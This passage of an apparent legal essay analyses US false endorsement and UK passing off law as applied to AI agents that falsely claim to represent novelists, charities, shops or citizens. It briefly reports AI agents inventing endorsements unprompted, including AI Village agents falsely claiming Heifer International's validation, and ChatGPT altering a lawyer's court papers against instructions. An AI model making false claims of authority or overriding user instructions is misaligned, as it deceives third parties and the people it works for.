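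That first opinion also refused immunity to Bradley Beers, the lawyer who prepared and filed a name certificate for the false entity. The judges changed that result in a replacement opinion dated February 27, 2026, as Mealey's *5th Circuit Amends Trademark Opinion, Now Finding Attorney Immune* (2026) reports. They held that Texas law protected Beers from damages because forming entities and filing papers is ordinary legal work for a client. An earlier panel had held that this immunity does not prevent an injunction. The immunity would not help a deployer who is not acting as somebody's lawyer.

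Not every court would extend the Act this far. During a union organizing campaign, a nursing home distributed material that used the machinists' union's mark without permission. The trial judge rejected the union's claim partly because the nursing home had used the mark in connection with the union's services rather than its own (Selya, 1996). The First Circuit affirmed because the union had too little evidence of confusion, without deciding whether the trial judge had read the statute correctly.

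In 2009 the Yes Men, a group of activist pranksters, held a press conference posing as the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that it had changed its position on climate legislation. The Chamber sued. EFF, the digital rights group that defended the pranksters, argued that the Lanham Act covers confusion only in a market for goods or services. The Chamber dropped the case in 2013 before a court could decide.

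### Permission that has ended

Unlike these defendants, some agents will have had permission and lost it. Larry Klayman founded and ran Judicial Watch, a conservative activist group, and left on bad terms in 2003. He later sued over material that linked him to the group. In *Klayman v. Judicial Watch* (2021), the D.C. Circuit rejected his false endorsement claim because the statement of affiliation was true when the group sent it out.

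A charity that ends its arrangement with a campaign consultant has no claim over letters the consultant's agent sent beforehand, even if officials read them afterward. It may have a claim over letters sent later, and the software could easily keep sending them if nobody changes its instructions. The charity should give the consultant clear written notice. In *Saliba*, a letter from the national party was enough to show that the unrecognized faction lacked permission, and Gibbons did not have to decide who had won the internal election.

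### Is a false claim to speak for someone protected speech?

Judges read the goods-or-services requirement narrowly, in part to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989) provides a more specific safeguard for films, books and other expressive works. Ginger Rogers, the dancer and film star, sued the makers of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two fictional Italian performers who made a career of imitating her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit held that the Act does not reach a title like this unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work, or the title explicitly misleads people about who made the work or what it contains. Audiences generally expect a title to describe a work's contents rather than name its maker.

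The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* safeguard in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a squeaking dog toy called "Bad Spaniels" that looked like a whiskey bottle, and lower courts had treated the joke as enough to apply *Rogers*. The justices held that *Rogers* does not apply when a defendant uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods. A court must then apply the ordinary likelihood-of-confusion test, even if the product also makes a joke. The opinion cited *United We Stand* with approval, and that helped Gibbons apply the same rule to a political party. The justices did not decide whether *Rogers* is right in other situations.

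*Rogers* should not protect an agent's statement that it writes on behalf of a charity, even if the letter that follows is about politics. The agent uses the charity's name to tell officials who is speaking, not to comment on the charity or tell a story. A novel about a swindler who pretends to represent a real charity would be different, because readers would take the name as part of the plot.

A deployer could still argue that the First Amendment protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. Wilkinson quotes one of the *Alvarez* opinions to argue that accurate information will normally counteract a lie, and he points out that the NAACP has ample means of replying. A charity can reply to a public article, but that remedy is much less useful against a private letter it has never seen. The *Alvarez* justices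 also treated laws against fraud and against impersonating government officials as different from the medals law.

Courts have not settled whether words generated by an AI system count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The question would matter less if a deployer had told the agent to write the letter, because the deployer could then claim the message as its own.

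### The charity's letter

Suppose an agent writes to a city council in the name of a housing charity and opposes a new shelter that the charity supports. In the Ninth Circuit, the charity has a good argument under *Yost*. It would need evidence that officials recognize its name, but that evidence need not be expensive. The Idaho group in *Yost* had no survey and relied on a reporter, a former state senator, a political science professor and a longtime federal land employee, who testified that they associated the name with the group.

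The deployer would reply that it has only sent a letter, whereas Hoffman and his colleagues had set up a rival organization. This reply is stronger for an individual with a grievance than for a lobbying business. *Lewis Brisbois* would help the charity in the Fifth Circuit, and Leval's reasoning would help it in the Second.

The charity would probably lose in the Fourth Circuit. Officials would be mistaken about its position on the shelter, and Wilkinson held that a policy position is neither a good nor a service. The charity could answer that he was discussing a critic, and that this letter also misleads officials about who wrote it. But he also described the use of a name to identify a speaker as part of "a sale, distribution, or advertisement", and a letter to a council is none of these in any ordinary sense.

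A request for donations would change the outcome almost anywhere. If the letter asks readers to support the charity through a link, the charity's name identifies the apparent recipient, which is Wilkinson's own example of a sufficient connection. Selling goods would have the same effect. IP Update's *Solidarity* describes a Ninth Circuit case in which Trader Joe's, the grocery chain, objected only to the tote bags and other merchandise that its workers' union sold. The court distinguished the case from those in which a union had used an employer's name just to identify itself.

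The charity must also satisfy *Lexmark*, which the Supreme Court decided long after *Yost*. A charity has no sales to lose, but a letter opposing its own cause could damage its reputation with donors and grant-makers. Its position would be weaker if it merely found the letter offensive.

Even a charity that wins its case might recover little money. The Idaho group received no damages because it admitted it was not claiming lost donations, and the hours its members had spent on the lawsuit did not count as loss. But it won an injunction, and the Ninth Circuit awarded it attorneys' fees for the appeal because the copying was deliberate. A charity that had registered its name beforehand could seek statutory damages if the other conditions were met. An injunction would not by itself reverse a vote the council had already taken.

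### The citizen's comment

False endorsement law almost certainly does not help a private citizen whose name an agent signs to a public comment. The comment offers no goods or services, and the citizen does not provide any under that name. Officials do not associate the name with a source of goods or services, so it does not function as a mark. The citizen also lacks the commercial interest that *Lexmark* requires. *Yost* does not help the citizen, because Boyle found that the Idaho group in that case had provided advocacy under its name for more than a decade.

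A citizen whose name was used without permission gains little from showing that someone was paid to produce the comments. An advocacy firm that sells a campaign of signed letters is selling a service, but it uses the citizen's name to persuade officials, who aren't its customers. The client who pays for the campaign may wrongly believe that every signer agreed, and that belief does concern the service. But the client wants thousands of signatures and doesn't care whose they are, so the citizen faces the same difficulty as the models in *Souza*, whose pictures the clubs could have replaced with any others.

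The answer might change for a citizen who sells expertise. If an agent signs a comment with the name of a hydrologist who advises water agencies for a fee, the agencies may well recognize the name, and the hydrologist could lose work over a foolish comment. Such hydrologists testify and write comments as part of their business, as the Idaho group did. Someone who has never offered such services has as much reason to object to a comment forged in their name, but cannot sue under this part of the Lanham Act.

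## What does passing off protect in the United Kingdom?

Passing off protects goodwill, so a British court first asks what goodwill the claimant has built up under a name. Whether the defendant was selling anything matters much less. This approach helps the charity but not the citizen. The tort is older than any trademark statute. In the Court of Appeal's *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd* (1998), Lord Justice Aldous traced it to an Elizabethan clothier whose rival had put the clothier's mark on badly made cloth.

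### The three elements

The modern test for passing off comes from *Reckitt & Colman v Borden* (1990), known as the Jif Lemon case, which concerned lemon juice sold in lemon-shaped bottles. Lord Justice Kitchin restated it in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015). The claimant must have goodwill, meaning that buyers associate the name or packaging with the claimant's goods or services. The defendant must have made a misrepresentation that leads, or is likely to lead, the public to believe that the defendant's goods or services are the claimant's. That mistaken belief must have damaged the claimant, or be likely to.

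A defendant can be liable for passing off without selling a counterfeit, if it suggests that the claimant is connected with the goods in a way that could harm the claimant's business. In *Harrods v Harrodian School* (1996), the department store failed to stop a London school from using a similar name. Lord Justice Millett said the public must believe that the claimant has taken responsibility for the quality of what the defendant offers. He gave sponsorship as an example of a connection that can fall short of this, because supporters of a local sports team know that its sponsor does not choose the players.

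An agent that says "I act for X" fits this description well, because people who deal with an agent expect a principal to stand behind it. The claim "X approves of this" fits less well. A reader who believed that Heifer International had "validated" the AI Village agents' benefits tool would not necessarily think that Heifer was responsible for its quality.

In a 1915 speech that Aldous quotes, Lord Parker said that a defendant who did not mean to deceive can still be liable for a misrepresentation, but may have to give up only the profits made after learning the truth. He also remarked that few defendants state the falsehood in words, and that most imply it by imitating a name or packaging. An AI agent that falsely writes "I represent this novelist" does state it in words, which is rarer and plainer evidence of misrepresentation.

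### The racing driver and the radio

It was long doubtful whether passing off covered endorsement. In *McCulloch v Lewis May* (1947), a children's broadcaster known as Uncle Mac could not stop a company from selling "Uncle Mac's Puffed Wheat", because he was not in the cereal business.

Eddie Irvine, a Formula One driver, persuaded a judge to abandon that reasoning. In 1999 the station Talk Radio, which was becoming the sports station TalkSport, mailed a promotional pack to 981 people who might buy advertising or recommend it to clients. The pack included a leaflet that showed Irvine in Ferrari racing gear, listening to a radio with the station's logo on it. The station had lawfully bought the photograph, but had replaced the mobile phone in Irvine's hand with the radio.

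Mr Justice Laddie ruled in 2002 that the claimant and defendant do not need to work in the same field. A person who alleges false endorsement must prove that they had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time of the defendant's actions. They must also prove that those actions gave a false message, which "a not insignificant section" of the defendant's market would understand to mean that the claimant had endorsed, recommended or approved the defendant's goods. This requirement is looser than Millett's, since nobody who saw the leaflet would have held Irvine responsible for the station's programs.

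Ian Phillips, the commercial manager of another racing team, received the pack and telephoned Irvine's manager to congratulate him on the deal, hoping to get a free radio out of it. The station replied that it had meant the picture as a joke, and that experienced advertising people would see that it was altered. In *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003), Lord Justice Jonathan Parker of the Court of Appeal thought neither point mattered. An audience can find a picture funny, or even notice that it is a fake, and still believe that the person in it agreed to its use.

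Laddie awarded Irvine £2,000, or about £2 a leaflet, because he considered the campaign very small. The Court of Appeal raised the sum to £25,000, although the entire mailing had cost the station about £11,400. The correct measure was the fee the station would have had to pay for Irvine's permission, not what it could have afforded. Irvine had said, without challenge, that he would not have endorsed the station for less than about £25,000, and his four endorsement deals that year were worth between roughly £35,000 and £125,000 each.

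This approach would suit a novelist who already sells endorsements, and the deployer could not reduce the damages merely because its agent had written to only thirty publishers. It is harder to apply to someone who, like Tom Waits, refuses such work and has no usual fee. In that case, a court can estimate a fee from trade practice and expert opinion, though with less confidence.

### Rihanna's T-shirt

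English law has no "image right" that lets celebrities control the use of their names or pictures, as Kitchin confirmed in *Fenty*. The singer Rihanna, whose legal name is Robyn Fenty, sued over a T-shirt that the fashion chain Topshop sold in 2012, of which it sold about 12,000. The shirt carried a picture that an independent photographer had taken during one of her video shoots and licensed to Topshop. Rihanna did not own the copyright, the labels did not mention her, and she had no evidence that any customer had been confused.

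She won because of the surrounding facts. The picture closely resembled the publicity for her recent album *Talk That Talk*, so fans could easily take it for an official image. Topshop had also advertised its connection with her. In 2010 it ran a competition to win a shopping appointment with her, which drew more than 1,300 entries in four days. Shortly before the shirt went on sale, it announced on Twitter that she was in its Oxford Circus store. The trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, found that many fans would buy the shirt because they thought she had approved it, and that she would lose sales of her own merchandise and some control over her reputation in fashion. His order allowed Topshop to keep selling the shirt if it clearly told customers that she had not approved it.

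Kitchin identified two requirements in merchandise cases. The name or picture must give customers a false message about the goods, and that message must affect their decision to buy. A fan who vaguely assumes that a license exists, but would buy a shirt anyway, does not help the claimant. English judges already apply a limit similar to the one Lemley and McKenna proposed for sponsorship claims in the United States.

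Fletcher and Mitchell, in *Court of Appeal found no love for Topshop tank*, call the result "the image right that dare not speak its name". The description is partly fair, because Topshop never said that Rihanna had approved the shirt. But the decision falls well short of creating a general image right. Lord Justice Underhill called the case "close to the borderline" and thought that neither the picture nor Topshop's earlier publicity would have been enough on its own.

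### False claims of membership or support

Organizations that do not sell endorsements have also won passing off cases. In *British Medical Association v Marsh* (1931), the doctors' professional body won against a medicine seller who had used its initials, although the association did not sell medicines. Humphreys' *Passing off* (2002), a law firm's digest of Laddie's *Irvine* ruling, lists *Marsh* among the decisions Laddie applied.

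The English case closest to a false claim of authority arose from a local election. In 2001 John Haycock stood for the town council in Bromyard, Herefordshire, and described himself on the nomination paper as "Countryside Alliance". The Alliance is a campaigning organization that then had about 95,000 members and was best known for defending hunting with dogs. Haycock was not a member, but he told a newspaper that he was trying to do the Alliance a favor. The Alliance had never put up a candidate for any election, and it particularly objected to Haycock because he had recently been an open associate of the far-right British National Party.

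The first judge refused an injunction because of *Kean v McGivan* (1982), in which the founder of a tiny party in the north of England failed to stop the much better known Social Democratic Party from using the same name. The court in *Kean* said that passing off generally does not protect people who don't trade. A week later, in *Burge & Anor v Haycock & Anor* (2001), three Court of Appeal judges granted the Alliance its injunction. They treated *Kean* as a decision about a party with no commercial activity or goodwill, and relied on cases in which charities, churches and professional bodies had protected their names. Towler's *Court of Appeal decision over political party breaks ground on passing off* quotes the Alliance's solicitor as saying that charities had never really been an exception to the rule.

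The order prohibited Haycock from representing, "expressly or by implication", that he was a member of the Alliance, had its support as a candidate or was otherwise associated with it. A court could use almost the same words in an order against a deployer whose agent implies authorization. Haycock remained free to say that he supported the Alliance's aims. Lord Justice Rix had worried about interfering in an election, but concluded that letting Haycock pose as an "authorised candidate" would deceive voters and undermine the democratic process.

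Haycock was not selling anything, but the judges did not treat that as an obstacle and accepted that the Alliance could suffer damage by losing control of its reputation, without losing any sales or donations. The American argument over whether a policy position counts as a service therefore has no close equivalent in the United Kingdom. In 2010 the food company Unilever obtained an interim order, based partly on passing off, to stop the British National Party from showing a jar of Marmite in an election broadcast.

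*Burge* is an imperfect precedent because the judges made a temporary order a week before the vote, and Haycock neither appeared nor had a lawyer. The Alliance also did some trading, selling mugs, tea towels and polo shirts. A deployer could cite Lord Diplock's list of requirements from 1980, which includes a misrepresentation made by "a trader in the course of trade". But Aldous did not think the list had permanently defined the tort, and a 1996 judgment cited in *Burge* had already applied the tort to a dispute between two diabetes charities.

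### Words under another person's name

Alan Clark, a Conservative politician, had published diaries that sold very well. From March 1997 the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, ran a weekly parody by Peter Bradshaw, first titled "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" and later "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". Bradshaw's name always appeared beneath the heading. According to The Independent's *Clark sues over spoof diaries*, Clark complained that readers thought he had written the column or at least permitted it.

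Mr Justice Lightman ruled for Clark in January 1998. He required proof that a substantial number of readers had been misled for more than a moment, according to the case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*. But The Independent quotes him as saying that it was no defense that readers would have avoided the mistake had they been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent". The newspaper that ran the column had to change its presentation and pay damages. Its editor promised to title the next column "Not Alan Clark's Diary".

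Bradshaw's byline named the correct author, but it did not correct the impression from the heading that someone else had written the piece. The new title directly contradicted that impression, as the vacuum cleaner company's disclaimer had.

Clark also won a claim for false attribution of authorship under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. This separate right protects people from being credited with works they did not write, and it doesn't require goodwill.

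### Can an AI agent be an "instrument of fraud"?

A claimant can sometimes stop passing off before it begins. In the 1990s two men and their businesses registered internet addresses containing the names of well-known companies, including marksandspencer.com, sainsbury.com and bt.org. They offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000 and said they would otherwise offer it to any other interested buyer. They did not trade as any of these companies.

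The trial judge said that there was "no such tort as going equipped for passing-off", but granted injunctions because the dealers were threatening to commit the tort. Aldous went further and held that registering a Marks & Spencer domain name was itself passing off, because anyone who looked up its owner would find One In A Million Limited and assume that the company was linked to the retailer.

He also held that courts can act against someone who holds an "instrument of fraud" or intends to supply one to others. A name is an instrument of fraud if it is so similar to another name that using it will inevitably lead to passing off. If the name also has innocent uses, the court considers the similarity, the defendant's intention, the type of trade and the other circumstances. It will grant an injunction if someone produced the name to enable passing off, the name suits that purpose and fraudulent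 use is likely. A person called Sainsbury could have used sainsbury.com honestly, but the dealers had chosen it for the supermarket's goodwill.

No court appears to have applied this doctrine to an AI agent. A general-purpose agent probably isn't an instrument of fraud, because it can write truthfully for anyone. Aldous gave the example of a wine producer, who is not liable if a waiter covers the bottle with a cloth and serves the wine as champagne. He took the same view of whisky exported to Ecuador, where others mixed it with cane spirit and sold it as Scotch. The whisky itself was not deceptive, although the exporters could be liable for taking part in the scheme.

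The answer should be different if someone has set up the agent in the novelist's name. Suppose a deployer registers a web address containing the name, has the agent sign its messages "on behalf of" the novelist, and tells it to approach publishers. The address is very like the ones in *One in a Million*. The signature accompanies every message, like a false champagne cork in a bottle, which a Victorian judge gave as an example of something a supplier must answer for. A business that sold ready-made "representatives" of famous authors would be equipping others to deceive.

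The novelist could then ask for an injunction before the agent had sent anything. But someone would first have to discover the agent's private instructions, which, unlike web addresses, do not appear on a public register.

The doctrine is less useful if the deployer asks only for a publishing deal and the agent chooses the novelist's name by itself, because nobody designed the agent to deceive. A deployer who learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running would look much less innocent. Either way, the novelist can bring an ordinary passing off claim, which does not require intent. Whether the developer would be jointly liable with the deployer is a separate question.

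### Getty's watermarks

The High Court considered company names in AI output in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on November 4, 2025. Getty, a photograph agency, sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complaining, among other things, that some generated pictures carried Getty or iStock watermarks. A watermark normally shows which agency supplied a photograph, so Getty alleged both infringement of its registered trademarks and passing off.

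Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found some infringement of the registered marks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that it involved limited instances of watermarks produced by early versions of the software. Getty had also relied on a rule that protects well-known marks from unfair exploitation and damage to their reputation. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that this claim failed partly because there was no evidence that the watermarks had changed anyone's economic behavior.

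The judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* did not rule on passing off because it would have added nothing to the trademark findings. The case doesn't establish whether AI output can amount to passing off, but it shows that a British court can find trademark infringement when software generates a mark. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI Focus on Trade Mark Infringement* reports that on December 16, 2025, she refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings and allowed Getty to appeal on copyright.

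Getty could rely on its trade mark registrations, while many novelists and small shops will have to rely on passing off alone. They would also need evidence of the messages an agent actually sent, because the finding in Getty's case covered only particular watermarks from particular versions of the model.

### The novelist and the shop

The novelist has a strong claim because *Clark* and *Irvine* show that a writer's reputation and an individual's name can both carry goodwill. A foreign novelist would need a market in the United Kingdom, as the French car maker Panhard et Levassor had when it stopped an English company from taking its name in 1901.

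The publishers would be mistaken about something that matters to them, which easily meets Kitchin's second hurdle. They would also expect the novelist to stand behind the offer, so the claim satisfies even Millett's stricter test. The deployer could object that the novelist sells books, not literary agency services, but *Irvine* removed the requirement that the parties share a field of activity. As under *Lexmark*, the deceived publishers cannot bring this claim, because the goodwill belongs to the novelist.

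A small shop can still have a claim. Laddie J said in *Sutherland v V2 Music Ltd* (2002) that passing off protects a small business's goodwill as much as a large one's, although a reputation can be too small to support a claim. In that case, a little-known funk band called Liberty 1 successfully objected to a new pop group's use of the name Liberty. A shop with a modest but loyal following should have enough of a reputation, at least where the agent is dealing with people who know the shop.

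The harder issue is what buyers believe. A claim over Amazon's "Buy for Me" would struggle to clear Kitchin's second hurdle, since buyers may not care whether the shop agreed to the listing. A claim over the hypothetical shopping agent would be stronger. If the agent writes "our store will replace damaged items", buyers will think that the shop is responsible for the sale, and some may order for that reason. *Fenty* also allows a court to consider the background, so a platform's publicity about its partner shops could count against it.

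The claim may succeed even if the deployer shows that the goods are genuine and that the shop was paid for them. The defendant in Lord Parker's 1915 case sold genuine Spalding footballs, but advertised old stock as the maker's newer and better model. An agent that sells a shop's discontinued goods as its current range does something similar. The complaints that reached the shop would help to show damage.

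### The charity and the citizen

*Burge* helps the charity more than any of the American decisions except perhaps *Yost*. A housing charity with donors and a public record has goodwill, and a letter in its name opposing a shelter the charity supports misrepresents its position. The Alliance argued that Haycock would make it harder to win public support and lobby successfully. A charity faces the same problem when a council receives contradictory letters in its name.

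The deployer could make the weak argument that council officials are neither customers nor donors, whereas the Bromyard voters were at least members of the public whose support the Alliance wanted. It is weak because persuading officials is part of a campaigning charity's work. The deployer would have a better defense if the agent wrote only that its user agreed with the charity's aims, just as Haycock was free to say that he agreed with the Alliance's. A new residents' group with a handful of members and no funds might lose a passing off claim for the same reason as the party in *Kean*.

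The private citizen's claim fails at the first element, goodwill. The agent's signature on the public comment is false, and officials may believe it, but the citizen's name attracts no customers or supporters. In *Kean*, Lord Justice Ackner said that there is generally no property in a name as such. He interpreted trade widely enough to include professional, artistic and literary work, so a consulting hydrologist could probably sue over a forged comment about water policy, but a retired neighbor with equally strong views could not.

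The citizen would have to rely on another claim. Section 84 fits best because the comment credits the citizen with words that someone else produced. However, it mainly covers works that reach the public, so it would apply more easily to a comment published online than to one that stays in an official's inbox. CMS's *Personality rights in the UK* also lists data protection, since a person's name is usually personal data, and defamation, which requires serious harm to reputation. An ordinary opinion about a planning rule is unlikely to cause such harm. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, considers this mix of laws inadequate for deepfakes and proposes an automatic personality right.

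## Who is liable when the agent makes the false claim on its own?

When an AI agent falsely claims to act for someone, the deployer is the most obvious defendant, even if it never expected the claim. Neither the Lanham Act nor passing off requires proof of intent. The deployer's fault mostly affects how much money it owes, but a developer's or platform's knowledge can determine whether it is liable at all.

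### Instructed, designed or unprompted

A false claim of authority can come from the user, the deployer or the model. The user and the deployer are often the same person, but when a business offers an agent to its customers, the business is the deployer and each customer is a user.

Suppose, in the novelist example, that a company sells a "publishing assistant" and a customer asks it to get a book deal. The customer might type "Tell them you represent her." The company might have written the claim into the agent's standing instructions, so that every email goes out "on behalf of" a famous writer. Or the model might have added the claim without anyone mentioning representation, because offers to publishers usually come from literary agents. The AI Village's false claims about Heifer International were also unprompted.

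Liability is harder to assign when the agent makes the claim unprompted, because no person chose the words. If a customer dictates the claim, the customer has used the novelist's name, and the company may only have supplied the tool. If the company designs the agent to make the claim, the company has used the name and can hardly say it didn't know.

Section 43(a) applies to "any person" who makes a misleading use of a name. The Act defines a person to include companies and other organizations, but not software. A deployer could still argue that it did not use the name, because the model produced it. Courts have heard a similar argument about human salespeople. In *AT&T v. Winback* (1994), AT&T complained that a long-distance reseller's independent sales representatives had told customers they were connected with AT&T. The trial judge declined to hold the reseller responsible for these statements.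 The Third Circuit disagreed with his approach and held that a business can be liable under agency principles for representatives who are not its employees. In *Electra*, the clubs faced the injunction even though outside contractors had picked the photographs.

A court can also hold the deployer liable without treating the software as a salesperson. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. On that view, the deployer is the sender of any email its agent sends.

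A company could use the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent to argue that its customer is liable. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges held that an AI agent is not a person under the federal hacking statute, and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents. The court concluded that the user was the one who gained access, and a company could similarly argue that its customer was the one who used the novelist's name. The argument would be weaker for an agent that writes from the company's own servers and email addresses, because Perplexity's agent ran on the customer's computer.

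One reason to hold the deployer liable without fault is that the deployer, unlike the novelist, can change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Such liability may still seem harsh for someone who asked an assistant for help and did not read every message it sent.

### Can a chatbot answer for itself?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered the argument that a company is not responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travelers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Air Canada's actual policy excluded applications made after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

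Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

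The decision has limited weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers noted that the airline never explained its argument. The case also does not establish strict liability, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness.

The *Moffatt* decision may be more useful to the publishers than to the novelist. Like Moffatt, the publishers relied on what a company's software told them, and under *Lexmark* they have no Lanham Act claim. They could try negligent misrepresentation instead, but they would have to show that the deployer owed a duty of care to strangers it had emailed, whereas Moffatt was already the airline's customer. The chatbot's answer contained a link to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against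 another. A warning on a deployer's own site that its agent makes mistakes would probably do little to protect the deployer, particularly if the publishers saw only the email.

An American judge took a similar approach to lawyers in December 2025. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *OnlyFans Defeats "Chatter Scam" Claim* reports that lawyer Celeste Boyd had used ChatGPT on court papers, and that it altered her research and writing although she had told it not to. The judge fined Boyd $3,000 and the firm she was working with $10,000. The fines show that instructing the software was no substitute for reading the result, but they don't establish that every user is liable for an assistant's unwanted additions, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file.

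### When a supplier knows enough

A developer that did not send the messages itself may be liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe. The Lanham Act does not mention this liability, so courts took it from the general law of torts. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a case in which some pharmacists had sold drug companies' generic pills under a brand name. Under that test, a supplier is liable if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it continues to supply someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

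*Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) traces the inducement rule to a 1924 case in which a salesman encouraged druggists to fill orders for Coco-Quinine with his company's Quin-Coco. A developer that advertised that its agent could approach publishers as any author's representative would be in much the same position as the salesman's employer.

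Most disputes are about what the company knew. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), eBay knew that many of the Tiffany goods on its site were counterfeit. The Second Circuit held that this general knowledge did not make eBay liable unless it also knew of particular listings or sellers and kept serving them. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge would not protect a company. Other courts have been stricter with flea market operators and landlords, holding them liable for ignoring widespread counterfeiting on their premises.

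Under *Tiffany*, a developer would not be liable to the novelist just because it knew that some users impersonate people. The novelist would have to tell the developer about the specific agent, ideally with copies of the emails, and the developer would have to fail to act. Notifying the developer is difficult in practice because an email usually does not show which company's model wrote it or which account was responsible. The novelist may need to sue the deployer before learning whom to notify.

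The test doesn't fit an unprompted claim well. The developer might not know of any dishonest customer, but might know from its own testing that its model tends to invent endorsements. A court following *Tiffany* would probably find this knowledge too general to make the developer liable. A court following the flea market cases might ask what the developer did to reduce the problem. Developers can reduce it, since the models in the AI Village behaved very differently from one another on the same task.

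### What Cox v. Sony may change

The Supreme Court narrowed the equivalent copyright rule on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers were sharing songs illegally. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but two would have kept a version of the old test based on knowledge (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The majority required intent, which a copyright owner must now prove by showing that the defendant actively encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about infringement is not enough.

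*Cox* does not mention *Inwood*, but Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will rely on *Cox*. Bernstein and colleagues think the defendants have a good argument. Judges created both forms of contributory liability from the same tort principles, and both place a similar burden on companies that must police their users. The Supreme Court also said in 1984 that the trademark test was narrower than the copyright test, but it is now broader. But *Inwood* is also a Supreme Court decision, and lower courts must follow it until the Court overrules it. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against a landlord and said she did not need to decide whether *Cox* applied.

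If courts adopt the *Cox* rule, developers of general-purpose models will face little risk from contributory claims. Their models have many honest uses, and ignoring the novelist's letter would not amount to encouragement. Litigants already expect *Cox* to matter for AI, since news organizations suing OpenAI dropped their contributory copyright claims after the decision. Under the *Cox* rule, plaintiffs would have more reason to argue that the developer itself used the name, as the publishers do in *Cohere*.

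### Knowledge in the United Kingdom

British law similarly distinguishes the main wrongdoer from those who help. In *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a clothing company run by a brother and sister, Kashif and Bushra Ahmed. The company infringed the trade marks of Beverly Hills Polo Club by selling goods marked "Santa Monica Polo Club", and it was liable whether or not it knew this. The Ahmeds were not personally liable, because nobody had shown that they knew the essential facts that made the company's use of the logo wrongful.

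Lord Leggatt based this knowledge requirement on a general principle about helping others commit civil wrongs, so it should also apply to passing off. A developer would then be liable as an accessory only if it knew that a deployer's agent was falsely claiming to represent the novelist. For registered trade marks, Hogarth Chambers' *Supreme Court says accessory liability for strict liability torts requires knowledge* (2024) concludes that a helper must at least know of the registration and of the likely confusion. In a passing off case, a letter from the novelist could give the developer the equivalent knowledge.

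To be liable, the developer must have procured the wrong or joined in a common plan to commit it. Knowledge alone would not be enough. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords refused to hold the manufacturer Amstrad liable for selling a twin tape deck that buyers could use to copy music illegally. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model looks to be in much the same position.

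### Section 230

American online companies have a further defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). It bars treating a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. This protects a website from many claims over its users' posts and can end a lawsuit early.

Section 230 has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property". A false endorsement claim based on a name that works as a mark should fall within the exception, so a platform would have to defend against it under *Inwood*. A claim that an agent misdescribed its license might fall outside it, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that the exception does not cover Lanham Act false advertising claims that involve no intellectual property.

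Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state publicity claims. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites accused of stealing its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, because otherwise a website would have to satisfy every state's different rules. Section 230 therefore barred the magazine's publicity claim. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a Philadelphia newsreader found that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a security camera picture of her. The Third Circuit let her sue under Pennsylvania's publicity statute, reasoning that the exception isn't limited to federal law. One judge dissented.

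The wording favors *Hepp*, because Congress wrote "federal" or "State" elsewhere in the same section when it meant only one of them. The Ninth Circuit's concern about conflicting state laws is reasonable, but it is an argument for Congress to amend the exception. The split matters most to people like Jane Smith, the unknown writer, who may have only a state claim and could bring it against a platform in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco.

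### Promises about who is talking

*N.Z. v. Fenix*, the case in which the judge fined Boyd, also shows how far Section 230 protects a platform that promises real human contact. Customers of OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, alleged that they had paid to chat with its models but that management agencies had hired "chatters" who posed as the models, worked from scripts and coaxed fans into spending more.

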